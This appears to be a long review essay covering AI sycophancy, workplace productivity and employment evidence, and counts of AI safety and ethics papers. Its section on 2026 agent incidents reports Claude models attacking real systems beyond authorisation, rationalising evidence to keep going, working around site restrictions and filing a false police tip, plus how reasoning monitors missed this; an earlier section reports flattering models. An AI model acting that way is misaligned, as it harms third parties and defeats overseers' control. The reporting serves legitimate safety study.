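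OpenAI's longer account is more useful because the company admits that staff had noticed something and that its process gave their observations too little weight. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let personality problems block a launch even when the metrics looked good. It was less sure of the cause, and called its explanation an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, and separating the effects of three changes would mean training up to eight versions of the model, one for each combination.

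There had been earlier warnings that people can approve of answers that aren't good. Sharma and colleagues reported in 2023 that the people who compare answers for training sometimes prefer a flattering one. The thumbs-up button in ChatGPT probably makes this worse, because users are rating flattery aimed at themselves, while contractors usually compare answers to a stranger's request.

### What flattering advice does to people

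People do not seem to discount flattery from a model. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports experiments in which people discussed personal conflicts with either a sycophantic model or a more neutral one. Those who got sycophantic advice were less willing to take steps to repair the conflict. They also rated the answers as better, trusted the model more and said they were more likely to use it again.

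Its exploratory analysis suggests one reason is that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or discuss that person's point of view. The effect did not seem limited to people who were vulnerable or knew little about technology.

The experiments measured what people said they would do, and some may have apologised anyway. The result is still a problem for training on ratings. If people give higher ratings to answers that make them less willing to make up with a friend, collecting more ratings will not correct the model, because the friend does not rate the answers. Similarly, on Twitter, removing insults to the reader left insults to everyone else, including the reader's political opponents. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning also leaves out other people the system affects, because it models only one human.

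### Agents that went beyond the task

The Claude incidents of 2026 were a different kind of failure. The models worked on their tasks in ways that the people who set those tasks had not wanted, and no user approved of the models' actions.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations during security tests. A fourth case came to light in August. In each test, a model had to retrieve a secret text from a target computer in an invented scenario. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. None of the instructions listed which systems the model was allowed to attack.

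At first the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, since the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In September Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about a model's beliefs from the model's own statements. Its new diagnosis had two parts:

- Biased reasoning: the models interpreted evidence selectively, in ways that justified carrying on.
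- Recklessness: the models kept trying to finish the task even when this could do harm.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers restarted the model from several points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. If the model had simply been mistaken about where it was, clearer signs that it was on the real internet should have stopped it. These signs made it more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies that saw the same evidence piece by piece, without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

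Even a small bias of this kind can matter. Suppose finishing the exercise has a value of 1 and attacking a real company has a value of -100. The model should then stop if it thinks there is more than about a 1% chance that the company is real. In the off-switch game, uncertainty gives a robot a reason to defer to people, and a model that explains away awkward evidence loses that reason.

Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because its name matched the fictional target's. It attacked less often when researchers added signs that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it concluded that the systems were real. But it continued in most reruns, so its good behaviour in the actual incident may have been luck.

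Anthropic looked for a single root cause in its training and did not find one. Biased reasoning appeared in some reinforcement learning runs but did not become more common as they went on. The company also tested its monitors on the incidents. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because the reasoning led it to classify the systems as simulated. Other monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

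### Forms, data and a false police tip

The company disclosed more cases on 9 October. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, the company described most of them as persistence, in which a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. Models submitted real forms, used a flaw in a university's server to complete a calculation, and accessed public data without paying the required fee. Some of this happened in evaluations and some in the company's own use. Many cases began with tasks that were unclear or impossible.

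Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia site about unsolved murders, it submitted a tip written as if by someone who recalled seeing a person matching the description, although the page described no suspect. The model's instructions prohibited logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms. Search Engine Journal reports that Anthropic interpreted the tip as example content, not an attempt to deceive anyone.

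Whoever wrote the instructions left out a rule against sending the police invented evidence because they took it for granted, much as the designers of Amodei and colleagues' vase-breaking robot did not think to mention the vase. Most people would not need to be told, and a list of prohibitions will always leave out something of this sort.

The police system marked the tip as spam, so it never reached investigators. The tip was dated 18 July. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, 81 days after that date, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip*. The police called the delay "unacceptable". The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* reports that US officials responded by requiring AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with security incidents involving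 their models. Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It had also agreed to an independent investigation of the security incidents by METR, with access to staff and records.

### How often, and compared with what

Incidents prove that failures can happen outside planned experiments, but counting them is a poor way to estimate how often they happen. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 records of security tests in which a model might have had internet access, and it found three incidents, made up of six runs. If each run is one record, that is about one in 23,500. When the company later recreated the conditions of the Mythos 5 case, that model took severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. None of these figures gives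 the rate in ordinary use. The first includes many tests in which nothing prompted the model to go too far. The other two come from a situation that researchers built to prompt it, and the newer models acted only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated.

Incident counts also depend on whether companies search for incidents, so a company that reports none may have safer models or may not have searched. Anthropic went on to scan about 481 million records and found no other case as serious as the four.

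These failures are consistent with the favourable laboratory results. OpenAI's contractors strongly preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, and InstructGPT almost certainly followed instructions better. But a preference rate is an average over typical requests, so it gives little information about rare failures. If a fault appears in one conversation in a thousand, a test of 1,000 conversations has a 37% chance of missing it. Among 500 million weekly users with one conversation each, the same fault would affect about 500,000 people.

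The contractors also judged single answers, which take a minute or two to read. Their comparisons do not cover agents that work alone for 10 to 34 hours, as the models in the security tests did. Approval on first reading also favoured the April update to GPT-4o, so a developer cannot tell from such a result whether an assistant has become more helpful or more flattering. Asking users a week later whether the advice had turned out well would be slower and more expensive, but it would test something that the reward signal had not already trained the model to produce. It would still not measure how the advice affected other people, such as a friend the user had quarrelled with.

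## Workplace trials and employment records

Some studies of AI's effects on work are trials that time people on particular tasks. Others use payroll and tax records to follow the jobs and pay of thousands or millions of people. In most trials, AI made the work faster. The records show little effect on total employment or average pay so far, but young people in jobs exposed to AI have fallen behind.

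### Writing and customer support

For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals online in early 2023, including marketers, consultants and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, and were told they could use it. The other half signed up for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups spent the same time registering. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the writing without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

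The comparison group took 27 minutes on the second task. The ChatGPT group took 11 minutes less, or about 40%, and the quality of its work was 18% higher. People who had done badly on the first task improved their grades and saved time, while those who had done well only saved time. The correlation between a person's first and second grades was 0.41 without ChatGPT and 0.14 with it. A third of the ChatGPT group handed in ChatGPT's text unedited, and people who spent longer editing did not get better grades.

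Noy and Zhang acknowledged that these tasks suited ChatGPT, since they required neither accurate facts nor knowledge of a particular company. In a follow-up survey, about a third of the people who didn't use ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked information about their customers or products.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,172 customer support agents doing their normal jobs at a software company. Some agents received a language model that followed their chats and suggested replies, which they could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced the tool in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who did not. For example, if agents with the tool went from 2.0 solved problems an hour to 2.4, while those without it went from 2.0 to 2.1, the estimated effect would be the difference between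 the two changes, 0.3 problems an hour, or 15% of the starting rate. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of anything that changes both groups equally, such as a simpler product, but it gives a wrong answer if one group was already improving faster.

The actual effect was also 15% on average. Less skilled and less experienced agents solved about 30% more problems an hour. The best agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their chats fell slightly. Agents with two months' experience and the tool did as well as those with more than six months' experience without it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the best agents' habits and spread them to others. Agents also seem to have learned from the tool, because they still did better than before when outages stopped its suggestions.

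Some groups of workers can do worse with AI even when the average improves. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) gives results for five groups of customer service agents at the Chinese company Alibaba. With AI, three groups answered 6% to 13% faster, one showed no clear change and one took about 9% longer.

### Programmers who thought they were faster

Trials with programmers have produced the most contradictory results. In *How much does AI impact development speed?*, Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) gave 96 Google engineers the same complex task and estimated that AI features cut the time spent on it by about 21%, with a wide margin of error.

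In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR (2025) found that developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. The study recruited 16 developers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 tasks they needed to do, and the researchers randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. When allowed AI, they mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They had expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%.

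Experience alone doesn't explain the difference, since the Google engineers were professionals too. The METR developers knew their code very well, so a tool that had never seen the project was less useful to them and had more chances to make mistakes. This would fit the customer support results, in which the best agents gained least. But 16 people is a small sample, and Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown.

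METR began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that AI now seemed to save the original group 18% of their time and the new group 4%. Both uncertainty ranges included zero, and METR considered the results unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants withheld some tasks they didn't want to do without it.

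A trial can miss much of AI's benefit if developers withhold tasks from it. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the rest, so it saves 25 of the 100 hours. If she withholds three of the tasks where AI helps, the trial covers seven tasks and measures a saving of 10 hours in 70, or 14%. One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR concluded that AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but that its trial couldn't show by how much.

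The 2025 slowdown was therefore measured with tools that programmers have since replaced. Noy and Zhang's warnings about facts and context also apply mainly to GPT-3.5, since later models can look things up. The finding that weaker workers gain more may be out of date too, because it comes from tools that suggest text to a person. Agents that do a whole task may favour people who are good at noticing when the result is wrong.

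Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first METR trial is a good reason to distrust their results. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that technical workers typically thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. They estimated that the increase in March 2025 had been 1.3 times, although METR's trial was measuring a slowdown among experienced developers at about that time. METR's staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

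### Danish chatbot users

The writing trial and the customer support study could not show what happened to wages or hiring. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could study both in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* because Danish registers contain every employee's monthly earnings, hours and occupation. They surveyed workers in 11 highly exposed occupations, including accountants, teachers and software developers. The latest round, in late 2024, had 25,000 respondents at 7,000 workplaces. They then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

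Chatbot users' earnings and hours did not change relative to those of non-users. The estimates rule out average effects larger than 2% by December 2024. The result was the same for daily users and for those who reported large productivity gains. Danish firms can hire and fire about as easily as American ones, and most of the workers negotiate their pay every year, so rigid labor rules probably do not explain the lack of change.

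The work itself did change. Among users, 85% said they spent the time they saved on other tasks. Where employers promoted chatbots, about 17% of users reported entirely new tasks, such as checking AI output or writing rules for its use, compared with 8% where employers did nothing. Users were also more likely to change occupation, and the earnings of those who did grew 12 percentage points faster than other workers'. This is weaker evidence of a benefit, because ambitious people may be quicker both to try a chatbot and to look for a better job.

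Workplaces that encouraged chatbot use also hired and lost staff at the same rates as other workplaces, including young staff.

### Young workers in American payrolls

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) reported that US employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to others, after adjusting for changes at their firms. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used payroll records from ADP, whose client firms employ over 26 million workers. Their update (2026) follows 3.5 to 5 million of these workers each month up to June 2026.

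Researchers ranked occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores and divided them into fifths. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with their employment in the other jobs (0.89/1.10 is about 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap.

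Employers hired fewer young workers for exposed jobs, but did not dismiss more of them from these jobs than from others. Total employment in the sample rose by 6%, and by 4% in the most exposed fifth, so there is no sign of general job loss. Base pay hardly differed between more and less exposed jobs, though the records leave out bonuses and shares.

Rising interest rates are another possible cause, because they discourage hiring. The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared the most and least exposed fifths of occupations again after adjusting for other differences between them.

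| Adjustment | Gap in employment growth at ages 22–25, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of college graduates | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Accounting for interest rates barely changes the gap, partly because the jobs that depend most on them, such as construction, have little exposure to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of this dependence comes from rate changes before 2020 and may not capture the effect on office work. Another possible cause is a 2022 tax change that stopped firms from deducting software development costs immediately, but the gap is similar when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded.

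Education is a stronger alternative explanation, since adjusting for it halves the gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues offer two interpretations. If AI mainly replaces what people learn at college, the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. If the pandemic damaged students' education, the smaller gap is closer to the truth. With all three adjustments, the remaining gap is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

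The relative position of exposed occupations was also falling before ChatGPT. These occupations had boomed during the pandemic, and their relative position has fallen by about 30 points since its peak in 2020. The first 13 points of that decline returned them to their 2018–2019 level by late 2022. A simple correction of the pandemic boom should have stopped there, but they fell another 17 points.

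The most serious doubt is about the sample, which includes few small firms and overrepresents exposed occupations. In a national household survey, the gap between 2022 and 2024 was about 2 points, with a range that includes zero, compared with 13 in the payroll records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the changes they found.

They also used data from Anthropic, which publishes an index of what people ask Claude to do. Claude labels each use as automating a task or helping a person with it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations with a high share of automating uses, by about 10% for each standard deviation in that share. It did not follow this pattern for uses that helped people. Anthropic sells Claude, so it benefits from evidence that people find Claude useful, and the index covers only its own customers. Similarly,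 the Eloundou scores came mostly from OpenAI staff. But the payroll result does not depend on either company's measure, because five other exposure measures gave similar results, including one that Brynjolfsson had published in 2018.

Humlum and Vestergaard found the same decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but firms that had adopted chatbots did not account for it. This is good evidence against the simplest explanation, that firms adopt chatbots and then stop hiring graduates, but it doesn't rule out AI as a cause. Firms without chatbots might hire fewer graduates because they lose clients to firms that have them, or because they expect AI to do the work soon. Brynjolfsson and colleagues raise both possibilities as problems with comparing adopters and non-adopters. The Danish records also end 18 months before the American ones.

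### What employers report

Employers sometimes attribute layoffs to AI. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs, an investment bank, counted 208,000 such layoffs in the United States between May 2023 and October 2026. This count leaves out unfilled vacancies, although payroll records show the change in hiring. Companies may also blame AI rather than admit that business is bad.

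Monthly counts of announced job cuts attributed to AI vary too much to be a good measure of what AI can do. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 such cuts in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. The count rose to 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026).

Surveys that also include firms without AI are more informative. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports the results of a 2026 OECD survey of over 8,000 employers and 22,000 workers in 13 countries. In the past year, 11% of firms using AI had cut staff, compared with 12% of firms not using it, and 39% of firms using AI had added staff. Of the firms using AI that cut staff, 9% said AI was a major reason and 24% a minor one. Where AI played a part, 47% of employers said it affected inexperienced staff more, and 9%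 said the opposite. That 47% amounts to only 1.7% of all firms using AI.

Managers seem to predict their use of AI better than its effect on jobs. TechInformed (2026), citing a US government working paper, reports that just over 20% of US businesses in late 2025 expected to be using AI within six months, and about 21% were. McKinsey's *AI job losses fall short of forecasts* (2026) found that 32% of those surveyed in 2025 expected AI to reduce their workforce, but only 14% reported a reduction a year later. Now 39% expect one in the next year.

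### How many people and firms use AI

Estimates of AI use depend on who is surveyed. Lichtenberg reports Census Bureau figures showing that 25.0% of US business establishments used AI by late 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) gives 17% to 20% for December 2025 to May 2026. Older figures are not comparable because, as the Federal Reserve (2026) explains, the Bureau asked about AI in "producing goods or services" until November 2025 and now asks about its use in any business function.

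In an August 2026 Gallup poll, 53% of employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% every day. Six months earlier, the figures were 50%, 28% and 13% (Kemp, 2026, *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*).

Most of the difference comes from whether a figure counts firms, their employees, or individual users. If nine firms have 5 employees each, a tenth has 55, and only the large firm uses AI, then 10% of firms use AI but 55% of employees work at a firm that does. If 20 people at the large firm use it themselves, 20% of all employees are users. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census working paper, shows the same effect in real data, where 18% of firms used AI but those firms had 32% of the jobs. Employees also use chatbots on their own initiative. At Danish workplaces that neither encouraged chatbot use nor provided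 chatbots, about 40% of employees had used them.

In a 2026 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 80% of respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% of organisations reported any gain in operating profit, according to ITPro. Respondents may misjudge their own productivity, as the METR developers did, whereas profit is recorded in company accounts. Consulting firms also sell advice on adopting AI, so they benefit from a finding that companies have bought the tools but not yet learned to profit from them.

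### Faster tasks and small totals

Forecasts of AI's economic effect differ widely. In 2025 Dario Amodei, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems" and later became head of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. The economist Daron Acemoglu predicted that it would add less than 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. US unemployment was 4% in November 2026, and the period covered by Amodei's prediction ends in 2030.

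A 40% saving on a task can be almost invisible in the whole economy. Take Gallup's 32% of employees who use AI at least a few times a week, and suppose that tasks like Noy and Zhang's fill a fifth of their working hours. If AI saves 40% of that time, the total saving is

0.32 × 0.20 × 0.40 ≈ 2.6% of all working hours

Spread over the four years since ChatGPT's release, this is well under 1% a year. It also raises output only if people use the time saved productively, and some of that time is spent on the tools themselves. The Saudi newspaper Okaz reports that in a Gallup survey of 21,648 employees, 21% of frequent users spent more time checking and correcting AI output.

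Humlum and Vestergaard expect the larger effects to come later. They compare chatbots to early office computers, which firms bought long before productivity statistics improved. Firms first pay for training, new procedures and supervision, and those costs can cancel out the early gains. Economists call this a productivity J-curve, because measured productivity dips before it rises. The account fits the Danish evidence well, but it is hard to refute early on, since a tool that never raised productivity would look the same at this stage.

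Spending on AI has already affected employment. Goldman Sachs estimates that by late 2026, construction related to data centres had added 319,000 more jobs since 2022 than its normal trend would have produced. These jobs end when the data centres are finished, unless more are built.

### Partial answers to the 2015 questions

Russell and colleagues asked in what order machines would take over jobs. Customer service may be among the first, since Infobae reports that Goldman Sachs found US call-centre employment 39% below its trend. Entry-level software and other office jobs may come next. This order is closer to Eloundou and colleagues' scores than to Frey and Osborne's, which rated low-paid work as most at risk. The doubts about the payroll sample also apply here.

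The Future of Life Institute's companion list included the question of how long displaced workers take to find new jobs. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) reports a Goldman Sachs study of more than 15,000 laid-off Americans from an official survey. The survey doesn't record whether AI caused a layoff, so the bank scored each person by their occupation's exposure to AI, their industry's use of it and whether the employer had abolished the position, and treated the top 30% as probably displaced by AI. Since 2025 this group has taken about a month longer than the others to find work and has been about 10 percentage points more likely to be jobless a year later. The two groups did not differ significantly before 2023, which supports the method, but a weak market for office workers could produce the same result.

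There is less evidence on wages. Chatbot users in Denmark earned no more or less than others, and US base pay has changed little. Among long-serving American workers who lost their jobs between 2023 and 2025 and found full-time work again, about 49% earned at least as much as before, compared with 62% in the previous survey. These figures cover layoffs of every kind, so they don't measure how much AI contributed.

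AI narrowed the gap between stronger and weaker workers in the writing trial and the customer support study. It may widen the gap between jobs, however, because people who use AI at work are more likely to have good jobs already. *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jones, 2026) reports this pattern from Gallup's data. Narrower gaps among employed people also do not help graduates who cannot find work. The larger fear of 2015 was that a very small group would collect most of the income. That fear concerns profits and share prices, which payroll records do not contain.

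The agenda's request for better economic measures has had some success. Researchers can now track hiring by age and occupation within weeks, and the Census Bureau regularly asks businesses about AI. It is as hard as it was in 2015 to settle whether GDP per head misstates the gains. If an accountant spends a saved hour checking a client's figures more carefully, the client is better off, but the accountant's pay and hours and her firm's sales may stay the same.

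## Paper counts and surveys of researchers

Counts of published papers show roughly how researchers divided their effort after 2015, and surveys show what they expected from AI. Both depend heavily on definitions, such as which papers count as safety research and what "human-level" means.

### Growth after 2015

In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) made an early count of papers from 1985 to 2019 on topics such as interpretability, value alignment, fairness and AI policy. They searched three databases and adjusted their search terms until about 90% of the sampled results were relevant. The number of papers grew markedly after 2015. Interpretability and explainable AI accounted for the largest share of the increase. Value alignment had far fewer papers but was growing fast, and AI policy had hardly any before 2018.

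Juric and colleagues considered most of the technical problems open. Researchers had not agreed on what an explanation is, and a system might produce plausible explanations that were wrong in harmful ways. Juric and colleagues thought value alignment mattered most in the long run, though its most interesting methods rested on unproven assumptions. There were many papers on governance but very few concrete policy proposals.

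The 2015 agendas may not have caused this growth. Deep learning spread in the same years, and DARPA began funding explanation research in 2017. *Expert Systems with Applications* and *IEEE Access* published the largest number of technical papers, and decision trees were among the most common methods, so many of the papers are probably ordinary engineering by people who wanted a readable model for a particular task. The count also leaves out work that never appeared in a journal. Juric and colleagues point out that many ideas appeared only on blogs, and that MIRI had decided not to publish most of its research.

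### Sorting 69,290 papers

Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort a much larger set of papers. They collected the main papers of ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, seven on machine learning and language processing and three on ethics and society. A model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four classes: safety, ethics, reliability and explainable AI, or everything else. In a second pass, a model removed papers in which safety or ethics was only a minor topic. That left 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers.

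Safety rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics. Within safety, interpretability fell from 55.9% to 32.5% and theoretical work on agents from 17.6% to 0.6%. Multiplying these shares by the yearly totals gives approximate numbers of papers:

| Papers | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Ethics | 318 | 1,213 |
| Safety | 34 | 1,282 |
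| Safety: interpretability | 19 | 417 |
| Safety: attacks, defences, training and evaluation | 6 | 769 |
| Safety: theory of agents | 6 | 8 |

Interpretability's share of safety papers fell by 23 percentage points, even though its number of papers rose about 22-fold. Work on the theory of agents, the kind that filled MIRI's 2014 list, lost almost all of its share, although its number of papers did not fall. It did not keep pace with the conferences, which accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020. Most of the new safety papers are about attacking language models to find their faults, or training and restricting them to behave better.

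The 2020 shares are based on 34 papers, so moving one paper to another category changes a share by about three points. If we treat the 34 as a random sample, the plausible range is about 40% to 71% for interpretability and 8% to 34% for theory. The 2025 figures are below these ranges, so the declines are probably real, but a difference as small as that between 56% and 50% could be due to chance.

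### What the sorting leaves out

The model followed Silva and Oduro's definitions, which limit safety to aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems. Explanations of decisions by narrow systems, such as image classifiers, go into the reliability class. Explanations meant for the people affected go into ethics, which had only 31 such papers in six years. LIME and most heat maps would therefore fall outside safety, although explaining decisions to people was one of the subjects the 2015 grants funded. The explanation research included in the safety count is mostly newer work on the insides of models.

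The definition of safety makes a large difference to such counts. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, had sorted papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition. Silva and Oduro's model classed only 27% of Roytburg and Miller's safety papers as safety. Of 344 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as explainability, it classed 19% as safety and 45% as reliability. The two studies' labels matched much more closely for ethics.

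Silva and Oduro also checked their results with a second model. The two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them in the first pass, but on only 85% about whether safety or ethics was more than a side note. Much of that 85% could be chance, since two models that each kept 77% of papers at random would agree about 65% of the time. One of the researchers read the abstracts of the 34 papers on which the models disagreed about this second question, and sided with the original model on 29. The check cannot catch mistakes that both models make.

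The 2015 agenda opened with jobs and wages, but the scheme has no heading for them. The nearest is "labor and data work", with 58 ethics papers. Economists publish elsewhere, so this count is weak evidence of how much they work on AI. The safety papers included 28 on governance, policy and strategy.

### Harm to people

Only 11% of the safety abstracts mentioned a harm that AI causes to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics abstracts. A single sentence about such a harm was enough for an abstract to count, but a general reference to "harmful content" or a mention of catastrophic risk alone was not. Part of the gap follows from the definitions, because ethics was defined as the study of harms to people, while a safety paper on keeping control of a dangerous system could be counted as mentioning no harm.

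The findings on methods don't have this problem. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated measurements. About 1% studied people, compared with roughly 10% of ethics papers. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Several papers had found that toxicity filters or alignment training harmed speakers of African American English, but they described this as an ethical problem and mostly appeared as ethics research. Silva and Oduro conclude that whether a harm is called "catastrophe" or "bias" depends on who is harmed, not on how severe the harm is.

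To find out why AI researchers so seldom study people, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17 of them for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026). Most agreed that such research was valuable, but they lacked time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value it less and to collaborate less across disciplines. The sample came mainly from one conference that promotes exchange between safety and ethics researchers, so researchers in general may be less interested than those surveyed. The lack of such research is a concern partly because many explainable AI methods were in use before anyone tested whether they improved decisions.

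### Two fields that seldom write together

Safety and ethics research had different origins. According to Dean, Gilbert and colleagues (2021), in *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research*, AI safety formed around the fear that AI systems could come to endanger humanity. Fairness research grew out of work on biased data and was encouraged by press investigations such as ProPublica's report on COMPAS.

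Roytburg and Miller measured how separate the safety and ethics fields had become. They labelled 6,442 papers by the proportion of safety and ethics terms they matched, labelled authors by their papers, and examined who had written together. Of the collaborations, 83.1% were within one field. With two groups of similar size, random pairing would give about half. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs from opposite fields, against 21.5% when the labels were shuffled.

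They also stressed that the links between the fields depend on a few people. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two fields. But the figure was 53% with shuffled labels, so most of this concentration comes from the ordinary shape of co-author networks, in which a few prolific people connect everybody. The split also looks less complete among established authors, since 51% of those with at least two papers had used terms from both fields.

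In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues describe the AI safety field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They trace it through four activities: online forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They imagine a student worried about AI who joins a reading group, finds the forums, takes a job at a company that builds language models, and reads safety papers from the forums in her spare time. The community also benefited from the large sums that Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, committed to its causes in 2022, and it outlasted the exchange's bankruptcy.

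This explains how a small group could keep its ideas alive and spread them into companies and governments, but it doesn't show that the ideas are false. The more practical worry is that outsiders have too little chance to correct them. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own institutions, these researchers left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

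### Did long-term risk displace present harms?

Critics argue that talent, money and attention are limited, so spending them on unlikely future catastrophes takes them away from people whom AI systems already harm. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Silva and Oduro think resources have been diverted in this way. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, who called the possibility that digital intelligence will replace people "a more serious threat to humanity than bias and discrimination". They also quote Max Tegmark saying that once everybody is extinct, other issues "cease to even matter". Tegmark had co-written the 2015 agenda, which raised concerns about income gaps along lines of race, class and gender.

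People who put extinction first can answer that it would be worse than any other harm. They also criticize ethics research with the "scoping argument", which holds that calls for justice or inclusivity are often too general for an engineer to act on. The first answer is incomplete, because where one more researcher would do the most good also depends on how likely extinction is and how far research can reduce the risk.

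The paper counts give the displacement claim limited support. Ethics papers nearly quadrupled between 2020 and 2025, and their share of all papers rose from 4.6% to 6.0%. Only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were about keeping control of AI systems, scheming, dangerous capabilities or biological risk, so catastrophic risks don't dominate the published research either. But the counts miss much of that work because companies and nonprofits publish it outside conferences, and they don't measure government attention. They also can't show how many ethics papers there would have been without the rise of safety.

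Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, object to the framing for a different reason. They reviewed 383 safety papers and found that most dealt with practical faults in existing systems, with noisy data and outliers the largest group. They argue that presenting the field as a response to extinction risk shuts out people who do this work and makes sceptics resist sensible precautions. Their search accepted any AI paper with a word beginning with "robust", which brought in a good deal of ordinary machine learning. Because it was wider than Silva and Oduro's search, it was almost bound to find a more practical field.

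In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simple view that any project that aims to reduce harm from AI is safety research, but note that this conflicts with how people in the field talk. On that view, Silva and Oduro's safety and ethics papers would belong to a single field that grew from about 5% of all papers in 2020 to 12% in 2025. The question of which displaced the other would then be about priorities within that field.

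### Asking researchers for dates

Forecasting is one of the four activities that Ahmed and colleagues list, and people had polled experts about human-level AI long before 2015. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) describes a 1972 poll in which Donald Michie asked the audience of a London lecture series how far away it was, and most answered 50 years or more. When Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran a poll in 2012 and 2013, the median respondent gave it an even chance of arriving by 2040. But *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) points out that only 29 of that poll's 170 respondents were leading AI experts, while 72 had attended a conference on artificial general intelligence, where people were probably keener on the idea than most.

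AI Impacts, which Katja Grace ran with money from the 2015 grants, surveyed a broader group, researchers who had published at leading machine learning conferences. It defined "high-level machine intelligence" as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It instead asked some respondents when machines could do every occupation. The dates are when the combined forecast reaches a 50% chance.

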